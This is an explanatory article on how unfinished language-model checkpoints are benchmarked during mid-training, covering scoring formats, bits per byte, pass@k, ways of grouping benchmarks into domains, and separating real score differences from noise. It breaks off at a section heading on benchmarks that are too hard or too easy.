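# How capability benchmarks for mid-training are organised: general, mathematical, coding, agent and long-context tests of unfinished language models

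## What mid-training is and how an unfinished model is tested

Mid-training is the stage of building a large language model between general pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, developers train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of mostly web text. Mid-training keeps this task but uses a smaller, more selective body of text, with more mathematics, code and questions with answers. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the stage as strengthening particular skills ahead of post-training, while a reserved share of general data preserves the model's existing abilities. Post-training then produces the assistant that users meet. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example prompts and answers, and often continues with reinforcement learning, in which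 the model attempts problems and training favours the attempts that succeed.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The smaller model, with seven billion parameters, was pre-trained on about 5.9 trillion tokens, three quarters of them from web pages. Mid-training added 100 billion tokens, less than two per cent of that amount, with just over a quarter from web pages. About a fifth was mathematics and another fifth code; academic PDFs, question-and-answer material, instructions and worked reasoning made up the rest. During mid-training, the model's average on mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.5 to 59.8, and its average on coding benchmarks from 19.8 to 31.9. Because such a short stage can change a model this much, developers want to test the model long before it is finished.

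Mid-training benchmarks test a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights at some point in training. During mid-training, a checkpoint is, at least in principle, a base model, which has been trained only to predict text and not yet to follow instructions.

### What changes, and where the stage begins and ends

Two settings typically change along with the data. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, usually falls, often to near zero. Developers call this annealing, and some use that word for the whole stage. *ReMiT* (2026) briefly gives the usual reasoning, which is that lowering the rate quickly lets the model absorb the better data and consolidates what it has learned. The context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, often grows. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats better data, a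 new learning-rate schedule and a longer context as three parts of a single stage.

Developers differ on whether extending the context is part of mid-training. Ettinger and colleagues kept Olmo 3's context at 8,192 tokens throughout mid-training and lengthened it to 65,536 in a separate stage afterwards. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models, counts the extension as part of mid-training. The larger models go through four mid-training stages, with context lengths of 32K, 128K, 512K and again 512K tokens, and train on about 1.9 trillion tokens in all. The Japanese project LLM-jp also extends the context during mid-training, from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens within a smaller run of 1.26 trillion tokens (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). Mid-training for *EngGPT2* (2026) began from a checkpoint that could already handle long inputs. Ettinger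 and colleagues add that Llama 3.1's developers extended the context before mid-training, Qwen's afterwards, and GLM 4.5's only after supervised fine-tuning.

"Mid-trained checkpoint" refers to different points in different pipelines, which affects which tests are suitable. A test built on 60,000-token documents makes sense for a K2-Horizon model at the end of mid-training, but not for Olmo 3 at the end of its own mid-training, because Olmo 3 has not yet been trained on text that long.

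The learning rate doesn't reliably define mid-training either. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) warm the learning rate up briefly and then hold it constant, but still call the stage midtraining. The training objective also varies. They include records of a model using software tools but exclude the tools' replies from the training loss, so that the model learns to write the commands and not the computer's output. All these cases share only their position in the pipeline and a deliberate change of data.

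Mid-training also differs from continued pre-training, in which a developer trains an existing model further on text from one field, such as medicine. According to Tu and colleagues, continued pre-training disregards the original optimiser state and data mix, so the model may lose some of its general ability, whereas mid-training deliberately blends in pre-training data and continues the earlier learning-rate schedule. The share of pre-training data varies considerably. It makes up half of the sampling weight for LLM-jp-4 and a fifth of the tokens for Singhal and colleagues. Their recipe is a borderline case because it starts from a converged model and sets a new, constant learning rate, as continued pre-training does. It counts as mid-training only because its purpose is to prepare a model for the same developer's post-training. The definition therefore rests partly on intent, and a reader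 who has only the weights could not always tell which of the two took place.

### Why a checkpoint is hard to test

A tester can ask a finished model a question and expect an answer. A base model continues text, so a bare question may lead it to produce an answer or, just as easily, four more questions, because exam papers on the web look like that. It also does not reliably follow instructions, call tools or hold a conversation. A poor result may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the test failed to elicit it.

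Modern mid-training data further complicates comparisons between models. The K2 Team includes conversations, instructions and agent records (logs of a model acting step by step through software) from the start of context extension. They warn that the resulting checkpoints have an advantage over other developers' base models and a disadvantage against fully post-trained ones. The only natural comparison is therefore with other checkpoints from the same pipeline, and the team publishes the scores only as reference points for how abilities develop.

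### Scoring formats

Because a base model only continues text, testers usually give it a few-shot prompt. They place a few solved examples before the real question, all in the same layout, and leave the last answer blank, so that the most likely continuation is an answer in that layout. They also set stop strings, which halt generation when they appear, because a base model that has answered will often go on to write the next question. Ettinger and colleagues used both methods, and when they tried their chat tests on base models, they put every prompt in a plain "Question:" and "Answer:" format.

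With such a prompt, a tester can collect the answer in several ways. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) compares two of them using a school science question that asks which piece of safety equipment keeps mould spores out of the respiratory system. In multiple choice by letter, the prompt lists safety goggles, breathing mask, rubber gloves and lead apron under A to D, and the tester compares the probabilities that the model gives to the four letters, so the model writes nothing. This method takes little compute and gives an unambiguous answer, but it works only if the model can connect a letter with the option beside it, which weak models often cannot do. All 49 models that Schaeffer and Koyejo scored this way stayed at chance.

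Ranking by probability avoids that problem. The prompt shows only the question, and the tester compares how probable the model finds each full answer, such as "safety goggles" or "breathing mask", as a continuation. Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole string, which puts longer answers at a disadvantage. Testers can rank by the raw log-probability or divide it by the number of characters or tokens, and the choice can change which option ranks first. Ettinger and colleagues choose the method separately for each benchmark.

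In free generation, the model writes an answer, and a script extracts the relevant part and compares it with a reference. For a mathematics problem, the model usually writes out its steps and the script picks out the final number. For short factual answers, testers often use F1, a measure of word overlap with an accepted answer. Both methods depend on the script extracting the answer correctly. Ettinger and colleagues found this problem when they tried instruction data containing special chat markers, reserved tokens that open and close a speaker's turn. The model began to emit the markers during tests, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. With the same chat layout in ordinary text, it scored 46.02. They attributed the drop mainly to disrupted answer parsing and removed the markers from the mid-training data.

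Lists of accepted answers are also often incomplete, so tests that rely on them count some right answers as wrong. Ettinger and colleagues therefore turned five sets of free-answer questions into multiple-choice versions. On CoQA, which asks a chain of questions about a passage, the base model of Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 12.4 when it had to write its answers and 95.8 when it chose among options. Guessing raises the second score somewhat but cannot explain such a large gap, so the first score is a poor measure of reading comprehension.

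Programs allow a stricter check. The tester runs the generated code in an isolated environment against a set of tests, and the code passes or fails regardless of how it is written. This requires infrastructure that can handle many samples. Ettinger and colleagues graded 17.2 million code samples while developing Olmo 3. Their settings for six benchmarks show which formats are used for which tests in practice.

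| Benchmark | Material | Solved examples in prompt | How the answer is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 5 | probability of the option letter; accuracy |
| HellaSwag | endings for everyday scenes | 5 | probability of each ending per character; accuracy |
| SQuAD | questions on a passage | 5 | short written answer; F1 |
| GSM8K | school word problems | 8 | final answer extracted; pass@1 and pass@4 from 8 samples |
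| HumanEval | Python functions to write | 3 | code run against tests; pass@1 and pass@16 from 32 samples |
| Minerva MATH, small-model version | harder mathematics problems | 4 | bits per byte of a human-written solution |

Scores are comparable only within one row of such a table. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which studies models that pass text repeatedly through the same layers, reports that GSM8K scores rose from 35.3 to 83.3 after mid-training on instruction data. However, the earlier score came from a plain prompt with five solved examples and the later one from a chat prompt with none, a mismatch the report notes. Some of the 48-point gain may come from the change in prompt format, and measuring how much would require using the same format before and after mid-training.

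### Bits per byte

The last row of the table uses a measure that needs no generation and no set of options. The tester feeds the model the question followed by the reference answer, and reads off the probability that the model gave to each token of that answer in turn. Multiplied together, these are the probability of the whole answer. Bits per byte (BPB) turns it into a cost:

BPB = −log₂ p(answer | question) ÷ length of the answer in bytes

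The numerator is the number of bits that an ideal compression scheme based on the model would need to store the answer. A lower score is better. Software usually reports log-probabilities in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. The formula used in practice, as in *TokEval* (2026), therefore adds up the negative log-probabilities of the tokens and divides the sum by the byte length times ln 2 (about 0.693).

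Suppose the reference answer is 20 bytes long and a checkpoint gives it a log-probability of −13.86 nats. Dividing 13.86 by 0.693 converts this to 20 bits, or 1.0 BPB over 20 bytes. A later checkpoint gives the same answer −11.09 nats, which is 16 bits, or 0.8 BPB. The answer has become sixteen times likelier, going from about one in a million to one in 65,536. If the tester asked both checkpoints to write the answer and required an exact match, both would almost certainly score zero, even over dozens of attempts. Developers favour BPB for small models because it measures progress that a pass-or-fail test cannot yet show.

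It also registers things that are not progress. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the cost of a correct multiple-choice answer into parts that add up exactly:

−log p(answer) = −log P(one of the options) − log P(the right option, given one of them) − log P(this wording, given the right option)

They call these the format, decision and rendering terms. Accuracy depends only on the decision term, which covers the choice among the options. For an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of about 39,000 tokens, a correct MMLU answer takes about 135 bits to encode on average, and about 95 of those are format. A trained model will split the bits differently, but a similar problem could arise in mid-training. Data full of questions and answers could lower a checkpoint's BPB simply by making it assign such text a higher probability, without making it any better at choosing correctly.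 Rendering matters most for mathematics and code, where many different solutions are right but BPB scores only one particular text.

BPB is harder to use for comparing model families, because they cut text into tokens with different tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo argue convincingly that BPB is not neutral between tokenizers, although many researchers, and the paper *TokEval*, regard it as neutral because its denominator depends only on the text. On English web text, they found that entirely untrained models obtain their best BPB with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, so some tokenizers have an advantage before training. Among 85 trained models that differed in their tokenizer, BPB correlated only weakly with task score on all four benchmarks they tried, at most 0.30 in size. *Apples to Apples* (2026) points out that per-byte comparisons are also distorted by language, since a character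 of Khmer script typically takes three bytes and a Latin letter one. These are reasons not to rank different developers' models by BPB, but they don't affect its ordinary use in mid-training, where the checkpoints share a tokenizer and the test text stays fixed.

### Pass@k

When a model does have to write a full solution, one attempt per problem is a noisy measure, because base models are usually sampled with some randomness. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Testers estimate it by drawing n samples, with n at least as large as k, and counting the c correct ones:

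pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of groups of k samples that contain no correct sample, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share that contain at least one. If fewer than k samples are wrong, every group contains a correct sample and the estimate is 1.

If two of ten samples are correct, 8 of the 10 possible groups of one sample contain only failures, so pass@1 is 1 − 8 ÷ 10, or 0.20. For k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible groups contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56 ÷ 252, or about 0.78. Treating 0.20 as the exact chance of success and computing 1 − 0.8⁵ gives only 0.67. This shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average when the number of samples is small.

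Pass@1 measures how reliably a checkpoint solves a problem, while pass@k for a larger k measures whether it can solve the problem at all. The latter matters for later training because reinforcement learning can reward only solutions that the model sometimes produces. Ettinger and colleagues set k at 16 where sampling that many answers was practical, matching the number of attempts per problem in their reinforcement learning. They observed that pass@16 was a rough upper limit on how much this training could improve results. The randomness setting has to stay fixed because it affects pass@k. For example, a model that always picks its most likely token gives the same answer every time, so its pass@16 equals its pass@1.

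### Three questions put to the same score

Developers use checkpoint scores to choose between data sources, check that a run is healthy, and estimate how good the finished model will be. A benchmark that works well for one of these purposes may work badly for another.

To choose data, the developer compares two runs that start from the same checkpoint and get the same number of tokens and the same tests, but use different data. Microanneals, which are short trial runs on a small mix, make this comparison with less compute. The benchmark must respond to the change in data, and the difference in scores must exceed chance variation. The absolute score matters little, as do the scores of other companies' models.

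The main measure of a run's health is the training loss, the model's average error at predicting the next token, which needs watching by the hour. The K2 Team save a checkpoint about every 250 steps. For their largest model, a monitor checks the recent loss every thirty minutes. If the loss exceeds one threshold for ten successive steps and a higher threshold for at least one of them, the monitor returns the run to a checkpoint from before the spike. But loss is a poor guide to ability once the data changes. In that model's mid-training, average loss was 0.65 at the end of the first stage and 0.51 at the start of the second. The K2 Team caution that such values are not comparable, since the data mix and the context length can both change between stages.

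Benchmarks can reveal damage that doesn't show up in the loss, such as a lost skill. But a model tested mid-run, while its learning rate is still high, scores worse than it would after annealing, which lowers the learning rate to zero. For a small model, developers can occasionally anneal a copy and test that. Ettinger and colleagues found that this took too much compute for their 32-billion-parameter model during pre-training, so they instead tested an average of the weights from four checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart.

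Estimating the finished model is the hardest of the three, because its quality depends on training that has not happened yet. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the goal as a nested expression in which mid-training is applied to the result of pre-training, post-training is applied to the result of that, and only the final model is scored. This expression does not guarantee that the checkpoint with the best score midway will yield the best finished model.

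Singhal and colleagues, who were preparing models to work as software agents, regard agent benchmarks as unreliable before post-training. They first tried substitutes that a base model can manage, including BPB on unseen code and a test of reconstructing a file from its edit history. Scores on these improved with mid-training but did not track results after post-training closely enough to guide decisions. The team now applies the same supervised fine-tuning to every checkpoint they compare, using 33 billion tokens for a quick check or 100 billion for their main claims, and tests the resulting models.

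## How benchmarks are sorted into domains

A developer comparing two candidate data mixes may have dozens of scores for each. The Olmo 3 base suite has 43 tasks, and some scores will usually rise while others fall. Developers therefore group benchmarks into domains. A domain is a set of benchmarks that developers report together as evidence of one broad capability, such as mathematics or coding. They often give the domain a single score, the unweighted average of its benchmark scores. For example, the larger Olmo 3 base model scored 80.6 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 61.2 on GSM Symbolic, which varies those problems, and 43.8 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Ettinger and colleagues report the average, 61.9, as the model's mathematics score.

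A domain's average score is informative only if its benchmarks measure roughly the same thing. Experts can group benchmarks by reading the questions and judging what each benchmark tests. Another method is to use scores to group benchmarks that rank models in a similar order. The two methods produce largely the same groups for mathematics and coding, but not for general knowledge and reasoning.

### Grouping by content

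Tu and colleagues sort 32 benchmarks by content into five domains.

| Domain | Ability | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| General | Knowledge | MMLU, MMLU-Pro, CMMLU, C-Eval |
| General | Reasoning | WinoGrande, HellaSwag, ARC-C, BBH, DROP, PIQA |
| Mathematical | Reasoning | GSM8K, MATH |
| Coding | Code generation | HumanEval, MBPP, MultiPL-E, DS-1000, LiveCodeBench, BigCodeBench |
| Coding | Code completion | RepoBench, CrossCodeEval |
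| Coding | Code fixing | SWE-bench, OctoPack, Defects4J |
| Coding | Code reasoning | CruxEval |
| Agent | Tool use | τ²-Bench, BFCL V3, ACEBench |
| Long-context | Reasoning | LongEval, MRCR, LongBench v2, RULER, HELMET |

They explain the table in one short paragraph, saying that mid-training evaluation keeps to established benchmarks and that the domains follow the aims of mid-training. They give no rule for deciding where a benchmark belongs, and the headings are based on different criteria. Mathematics and coding are subjects, long context is a property of the input, and "agent" describes a way of working in which the model uses tools over several steps. A benchmark can therefore fit more than one heading. SWE-bench, in which a model must resolve real issues reported in software projects, appears under code fixing, although developers widely use it to test agents. RepoBench tests code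 completion across a whole repository, so it could also count as a long-context test.

The table lists reasoning as an ability in four of the five domains. To find out whether mid-training had improved reasoning, a developer would have to check benchmarks in all four, and nothing in the table suggests that their scores would rise or fall together. The benchmarks are also unevenly distributed, with twelve for coding and two for mathematics. Only one, CruxEval, tests code reasoning.

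The table also has no row for two of the survey's own training objectives, instruction following and multilingual ability. Elsewhere, Tu and colleagues list which of eight objectives the developers of 16 models pursued in mid-training. The developers of Phi-4, Kimi K1.5 and Yi-Lightning pursued both of the missing ones, so the table would not have helped them check either. CMMLU and C-Eval consist of Chinese exam questions, but the table classes them as tests of knowledge. They also cannot measure progress in languages with little training text, which Tu and colleagues describe as a particular focus of multilingual mid-training.

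Leaving out instruction following is easier to defend, because a base model does not reliably follow instructions. But then the agent domain should be left out for the same reason. In τ²-Bench, for instance, the model must converse with a simulated user while both act on a shared system. This requires a finished model, as do the other two tool-use tests and SWE-bench in its usual form. Tu and colleagues don't say how to prompt a checkpoint for any of these tests. Their table is therefore more useful as a list of abilities developers eventually want than as a plan for testing an unfinished model.

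Mo and colleagues list 17 benchmarks in a table, which gives the number of solved examples in the prompt for all but the two long-context tests. They sort the benchmarks into five domains: general, mathematics and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), coding, multilingual, and long context. None of the domains covers agent ability.

Some of their groupings are equally debatable. MGSM, a set of school word problems in several languages, counts as multilingual but could just as well count as mathematics. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, is grouped with mathematics, while ARC, a set of school science questions, is under general. These choices are reasonable, but they affect the averages. If a data mix improved only science knowledge, the ARC gain would show up in one domain and the GPQA gain in another.

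### Grouping by how benchmarks rank models

Ettinger and colleagues choose training data to improve a capability such as coding, rather than to raise the score on one benchmark such as DS-1000. They therefore wanted to group benchmarks whose scores would respond similarly to a change in the data. To find these groups, they collected about 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) made by other developers, and assumed that two benchmarks measure similar abilities if they rank models similarly.

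To form the groups they used Ward's method, a standard form of hierarchical clustering. Every benchmark starts as a cluster of its own. At each step, the procedure merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters. For clusters A and B with n_A and n_B members, the cost of a merger is:

cost = (n_A × n_B) ÷ (n_A + n_B) × d²

Here d is the distance between the average profiles of the two clusters, where a profile is the list of the models' results on one benchmark. The following made-up example uses the ranks of four models on three benchmarks, with 1 for the best model.

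| Model | School word problems | Competition mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Large model B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Small model C | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Small model D | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The two mathematics tests have identical profiles, so they merge first, adding 0 to the within-group sum of squares. The trivia profile differs from theirs by one place for each of the four models, so d² is 4. Adding trivia to the pair therefore increases the sum by 2 ÷ 3 × 4, or about 2.7.

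Without a threshold, the procedure ends with every benchmark in one cluster. In the example, mathematics and trivia remain separate domains at a threshold of 2 but merge into a single domain at 3. Ettinger and colleagues set their threshold by hand to balance the number of clusters against how finely they divide the benchmarks.

The merging rule may matter less than the threshold. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) clusters benchmarks by the scores of 52 models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Four common merging rules, including Ward's, gave fundamentally similar results. Because noise and outliers can easily distort this kind of clustering, the study also checks how strongly the benchmarks within each cluster correlate.

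Ettinger and colleagues did not use the output of the procedure as it stood. They moved a few benchmarks so that each cluster had a consistent format. For example, all tests that require running code went into the same cluster. They also divided the multiple-choice tests into STEM and other subjects. The result was six clusters:

- multiple-choice questions in STEM subjects
- multiple-choice questions in other subjects
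- generative question answering, which combines short written answers with some tests that rank full answers by probability
- mathematics
- code
- code infilling, in which the model supplies a missing piece in the middle of a program

Ettinger and colleagues have no cluster for agent tasks, and they use a separate suite for long context, in the later context-extension stage. They left CruxEval, which asks a model to predict the input or output of a short program, out of the code average because its scores were too noisy, although they regard the ability it tests as relevant and distinct. A developer who followed their grouping would therefore have a code average that omits the only test of code reasoning in the five-domain table.

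Several familiar benchmarks end up in different places in the three schemes:

| Benchmark | Tu and colleagues | Mo and colleagues | Ettinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General, knowledge | General | Split by subject between the two multiple-choice clusters |
| ARC | General, reasoning | General | STEM multiple choice |
| HellaSwag | General, reasoning | General | Generative question answering |
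| DROP | General, reasoning | Not listed | Generative question answering; a converted version in non-STEM multiple choice |
| MATH | Mathematical | Mathematics and STEM | Mathematics |
| HumanEval | Coding, generation | Coding | Code; a modified version in code infilling |

The mathematics and coding domains stay almost the same when the sorting method changes, while the general domain splits up, mostly by question format. The agreement on coding is weaker evidence than it seems because Ettinger and colleagues manually grouped all the tests that run code. The division between STEM and other multiple-choice questions also depends on expert judgement about content, so their scheme combines the two approaches.

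### Whether the same ranking means the same ability

Different tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should give different results (discriminant validity). *BenchBrowser* (2026), which presents a tool for finding test questions relevant to a particular use, describes convergent validity as an often untested assumption. In its comparisons, agreement between model rankings varied sharply from one use to another.

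The Olmo 3 procedure relies on the converse assumption, that tests which rank models alike measure the same ability. This does not follow even if convergent validity holds perfectly, because rankings can agree for other reasons, most obviously because some models are better than others at nearly everything.

The example with four models shows the problem. Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, is:

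ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

In this formula, d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. For mathematics and trivia, the four squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24 ÷ 60, or 0.6. This substantial correlation comes entirely from the large models beating the small ones on both tests. Within each size group, the model that ranks higher in mathematics ranks lower in trivia.

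Real data shows a similar pattern. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) sorts 409 models into clusters that correspond to tiers of overall capability. It also clusters twelve benchmarks by how strongly they correlate. Ten fall into one block, and only τ²-Bench and IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, branch off from it. These results come from a different set of models and benchmarks, so they do not refute the Olmo 3 clusters. But they suggest that rankings support separate agent and instruction-following domains better than they support many of the usual divisions. The Olmo 3 scheme has no cluster for either ability.

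The choice of models can also change the result. If the example included only the two large models, the correlation between mathematics and trivia would fall from 0.6 to −1. Benchmarks look more alike when the models vary widely in size, and differences in training data show more clearly when the models are similar in size. Several models from one family can provide little more evidence than a single model, because they share much of their data and design.

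The 70 models in the Olmo 3 pool came from other developers and differed in many respects at once, whereas candidate mid-training checkpoints usually share a size, a tokenizer and all of their pre-training. Two benchmarks could therefore rank the 70 models almost identically, yet their scores could change differently when one developer adds more code to a mix. Grouping benchmarks by how their scores change across trial runs on different data would test more directly whether they measure similar effects of the data, but it would require many runs.

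Rankings also depend on question format. Ettinger and colleagues found that tests with short written answers rank models similarly to tests that compare the probabilities of full answers, but differently from multiple-choice tests answered by letter. On DROP, which asks questions about a passage, OLMo 2 32B beat Qwen 2.5 32B by 76.3 to 53.7 when the models wrote their answers, but lost by 68.6 to 86.6 on the multiple-choice version. Heineman (2026), in *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, calls the grouping "format-driven" because tests moved to another group when the team converted them from written answers to multiple choice. Part of this may reflect a real difference in ability, since recognising an answer is easier than producing one. But the subject matter stayed the same, so the move is not evidence that the tests cover different subjects.

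Two teams running the same benchmark can rank models differently because they format it differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares its rankings of three models on 14 benchmarks with those from HELM, a public evaluation project. The study leaves four of these benchmarks out of its main analysis because they were too sensitive to formatting. On the other ten, the average rank correlation was 0.74. This is a coarse check, because three models can be ranked in only six ways, but it shows that a benchmark's ranking depends partly on the test set-up. The study also drops four saturated benchmarks, on which the best model was barely ahead of the median one.

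Several Olmo 3 results would cause similar problems for clustering. Among twelve smaller base models, Nemotron Nano 9B came second on GSM8K with 82.3 and last on MATH with 4.5. The low MATH score is more likely due to a failure to elicit or extract the model's answers than to an inability to do harder mathematics, but a clustering procedure would count the gap as evidence that the two tests measure different abilities. On the multiple-choice version of SQuAD, ten of the twelve larger models scored between 97.4 and 98.2, so their order on that test is very weak evidence about their reading comprehension.

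The best reply to these objections is that the clusters do not have to correspond to distinct abilities. Ettinger and colleagues wanted the clusters to match the level at which the team makes decisions about data. A developer choosing between more mathematics and more code needs a useful score for each, even if both scores depend partly on the same underlying skill. On this view, the clusters should be judged by how their scores respond to changes in the data, and agreement among 70 finished or unfinished models is only an easier substitute for that test.

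Ettinger and colleagues provide some direct evidence in one of their pre-training experiments. They trained models with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using data mixes optimised for question answering, mathematics or code, and compared these mixes with one that kept the data's natural proportions. The results are in bits per byte, so lower is better.

| Data mix | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
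|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
| Optimised for question answering | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
| Optimised for mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| Optimised for code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |

Each optimised mix gave the best result in its own domain, so these groups are distinct enough to guide choices between data mixes. But they are far from independent, since the mathematics mix lowered the code score by 0.095, nearly as much as the code mix did (0.111). The experiment also used only three broad groups, so it supports separating mathematics, code and question answering but not the finer division into six clusters.

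By the same standard, the scheme lacks a cluster for the instructions and worked reasoning that Ettinger and colleagues added to the mid-training mix to prepare the model for post-training. They relied primarily on the main suite because most of its disagreements with their adapted chat tests appeared to be noise.

Benchmarks within one domain can also respond differently to the same data. In a microanneal with ten billion tokens, half web text and half synthetic code, HumanEval rose from 21.5 to 26.5 and MBPP, another test of writing short Python programs, rose from 27.1 to 34.9. CruxEval, which tests predicting what code will do, fell from 35.5 to 33.3. Practice in writing code may do little for this skill, or the two-point drop could be chance.

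## Telling a real difference from noise

The two-point fall on CruxEval could be chance, because benchmark scores move a little even when a change of data has no effect. One cause is sampling error. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, and another set of equally hard questions would give a slightly different score. The other cause is checkpoint noise. The weights keep changing during training, so two checkpoints saved close together answer some questions differently, although neither is better overall. Adding questions reduces sampling error but may do little to reduce checkpoint noise.

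### How many questions a comparison needs

If a model has a chance p of answering a randomly chosen question correctly, the standard error of its score on n questions is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a benchmark score is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. At 50% accuracy, it is 1.6 percentage points on 1,000 questions and 3.9 points on the 164 problems of HumanEval. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

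The trial run that lowered the CruxEval score also raised the HumanEval score by five points, or about eight problems. If the two models had attempted different sets of 164 problems, the standard error of the difference would be 4.7 points, and the gain would barely exceed it.

But both models attempted the same problems, which makes the comparison more precise. An unusually hard selection of problems lowers both scores, and this shared bad luck cancels out in the difference. Only the questions on which the models disagree matter. Suppose two checkpoints answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on 450 and both are wrong on 440. The first alone is right on 70, and the second alone on 40, so they score 52% and 49%. With b and c as the shares that only one model gets right (0.07 and 0.04), the standard error of the difference is:

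standard error = √((b + c − (b − c)²) ÷ n)

This gives a standard error of 1.0 point, whereas treating the two scores as independent gives 2.2. The three-point gap is therefore almost three standard errors instead of 1.3. The benefit is greatest when two models agree on most questions, as checkpoints that share all of their pre-training often do. To use this method, a developer has to keep the result for every question, not just the two overall scores.

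When a model writes its answers, random sampling adds further variation, so Ettinger and colleagues drew more samples per problem for pass@k, including 32 on HumanEval. The benefit depends on the model. If a checkpoint had a 50% chance of solving each HumanEval problem, making 32 attempts at each instead of one would cut the standard error from 3.9 points to 0.7. Extra attempts would not reduce the error if the checkpoint always solved half of the problems and never solved the others. Ettinger and colleagues also replaced 1,000-question subsets with full test sets, which lowers the standard error at 50% accuracy from 1.6 points to 0.5 for a benchmark with 10,000 questions.

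### Signal, noise and their ratio

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied checkpoint noise on 30 benchmarks. They used 465 models, counting each saved checkpoint as a separate model. Nearly half were small models from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), trained on 25 different collections of pre-training data. The rest included 73 open-weight base models and the last 30 checkpoints of each of four OLMo 2 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

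Heineman and colleagues also trained twenty models with one billion parameters each to compare sources of noise. Ten differed only in their random starting weights, and ten only in the order of their training data. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between the last checkpoints of a run also varied more with the starting weights (R² = 0.82) and the data order (R² = 0.86), and fluctuated more over the whole run (R² = 0.95). They therefore used the fluctuation between the last checkpoints as their measure of noise, because it needs no extra training runs.

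These correlations show which benchmarks are noisy, but not that the different sources produce equal amounts of noise. A developer comparing two trial runs also has to allow for variation between runs. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some data collections, scores on most tests had a standard deviation of up to two points across repeated runs of their largest models.

The definitions are:

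noise = √(Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² ÷ (n − 1)) ÷ m̄

signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ mean score

signal-to-noise ratio = signal ÷ noise

In the first formula, the mᵢ are the scores of the last n checkpoints of one run and m̄ is their mean. The signal is calculated from the final scores of a group of models trained with similar compute. Dividing by the mean lets us compare benchmarks that use different units.

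Suppose five models score 40, 44, 46, 48 and 52. The signal is their range divided by their mean, 12/46, or about 0.26. If the last five checkpoints of one model score 45, 47, 46, 44 and 48, the noise is their standard deviation divided by their mean, 1.58/46, or about 0.034. The signal-to-noise ratio is about 7.6. If the five models had the same mean but a range of only 4, the ratio would be about 2.5.

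This measure of signal depends only on the best and the worst model. Heineman and colleagues tried more than twenty alternatives, and the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their mean worked almost as well. A high signal-to-noise ratio doesn't make every comparison reliable. If a benchmark had a ratio of 7.6 and 25 models were spread evenly over its range of scores, neighbouring models would be only a third of a standard deviation of the noise apart.

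To test whether the signal-to-noise ratio is useful, the team compared it with decision accuracy. A developer who trains a small model on each of two data collections will usually pick the collection that gives the better model. Decision accuracy is the share of such pairs that small and larger models rank in the same order. The 25 collections form 300 pairs, and guessing would be right for about half of them. Across benchmarks, the ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well.

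Adding questions generally improved the benchmarks up to about 1,000 questions, after which some gained little. AutoBencher has about 30,000 questions, written by a language model, yet it had more checkpoint noise than any of the five other benchmarks in the comparison, and even a 300-question sample of ARC Easy fluctuated less.

BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, has little sampling error but a lot of checkpoint noise, plausibly because a small change in a model's tendency to answer "yes" can alter many answers at once. Ettinger and colleagues dropped BoolQ from the Olmo 3 suite and CruxEval from the code average because a single erratic benchmark can make an average unreliable.

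Heineman and colleagues found that an average over several benchmarks can have a lower signal-to-noise ratio than a single benchmark. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the ratio was only 1.0 for the average over knowledge tests, but 27 for TriviaQA alone. They recommend comparing models on individual benchmarks in such cases.

The team also ranked the subjects in MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio and kept only the top 16, which raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. They suspected that noisy subjects contain more faulty questions. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak support, because about seven would be expected there by chance. A score based on 16 subjects also no longer covers all 57 that MMLU was meant to survey.

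Averaging the scores of the last five checkpoints requires only extra testing. With the usual metrics, such as accuracy, this raised decision accuracy for the average of all 30 benchmarks from 62% to 77%. On most individual benchmarks, decision accuracy changed by a point or two at most, and on some it fell slightly. At almost any step during training, a moving average of the scores also predicted the final ranking of two runs better than a single checkpoint did.

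### Benchmarks that are too hard or too easy

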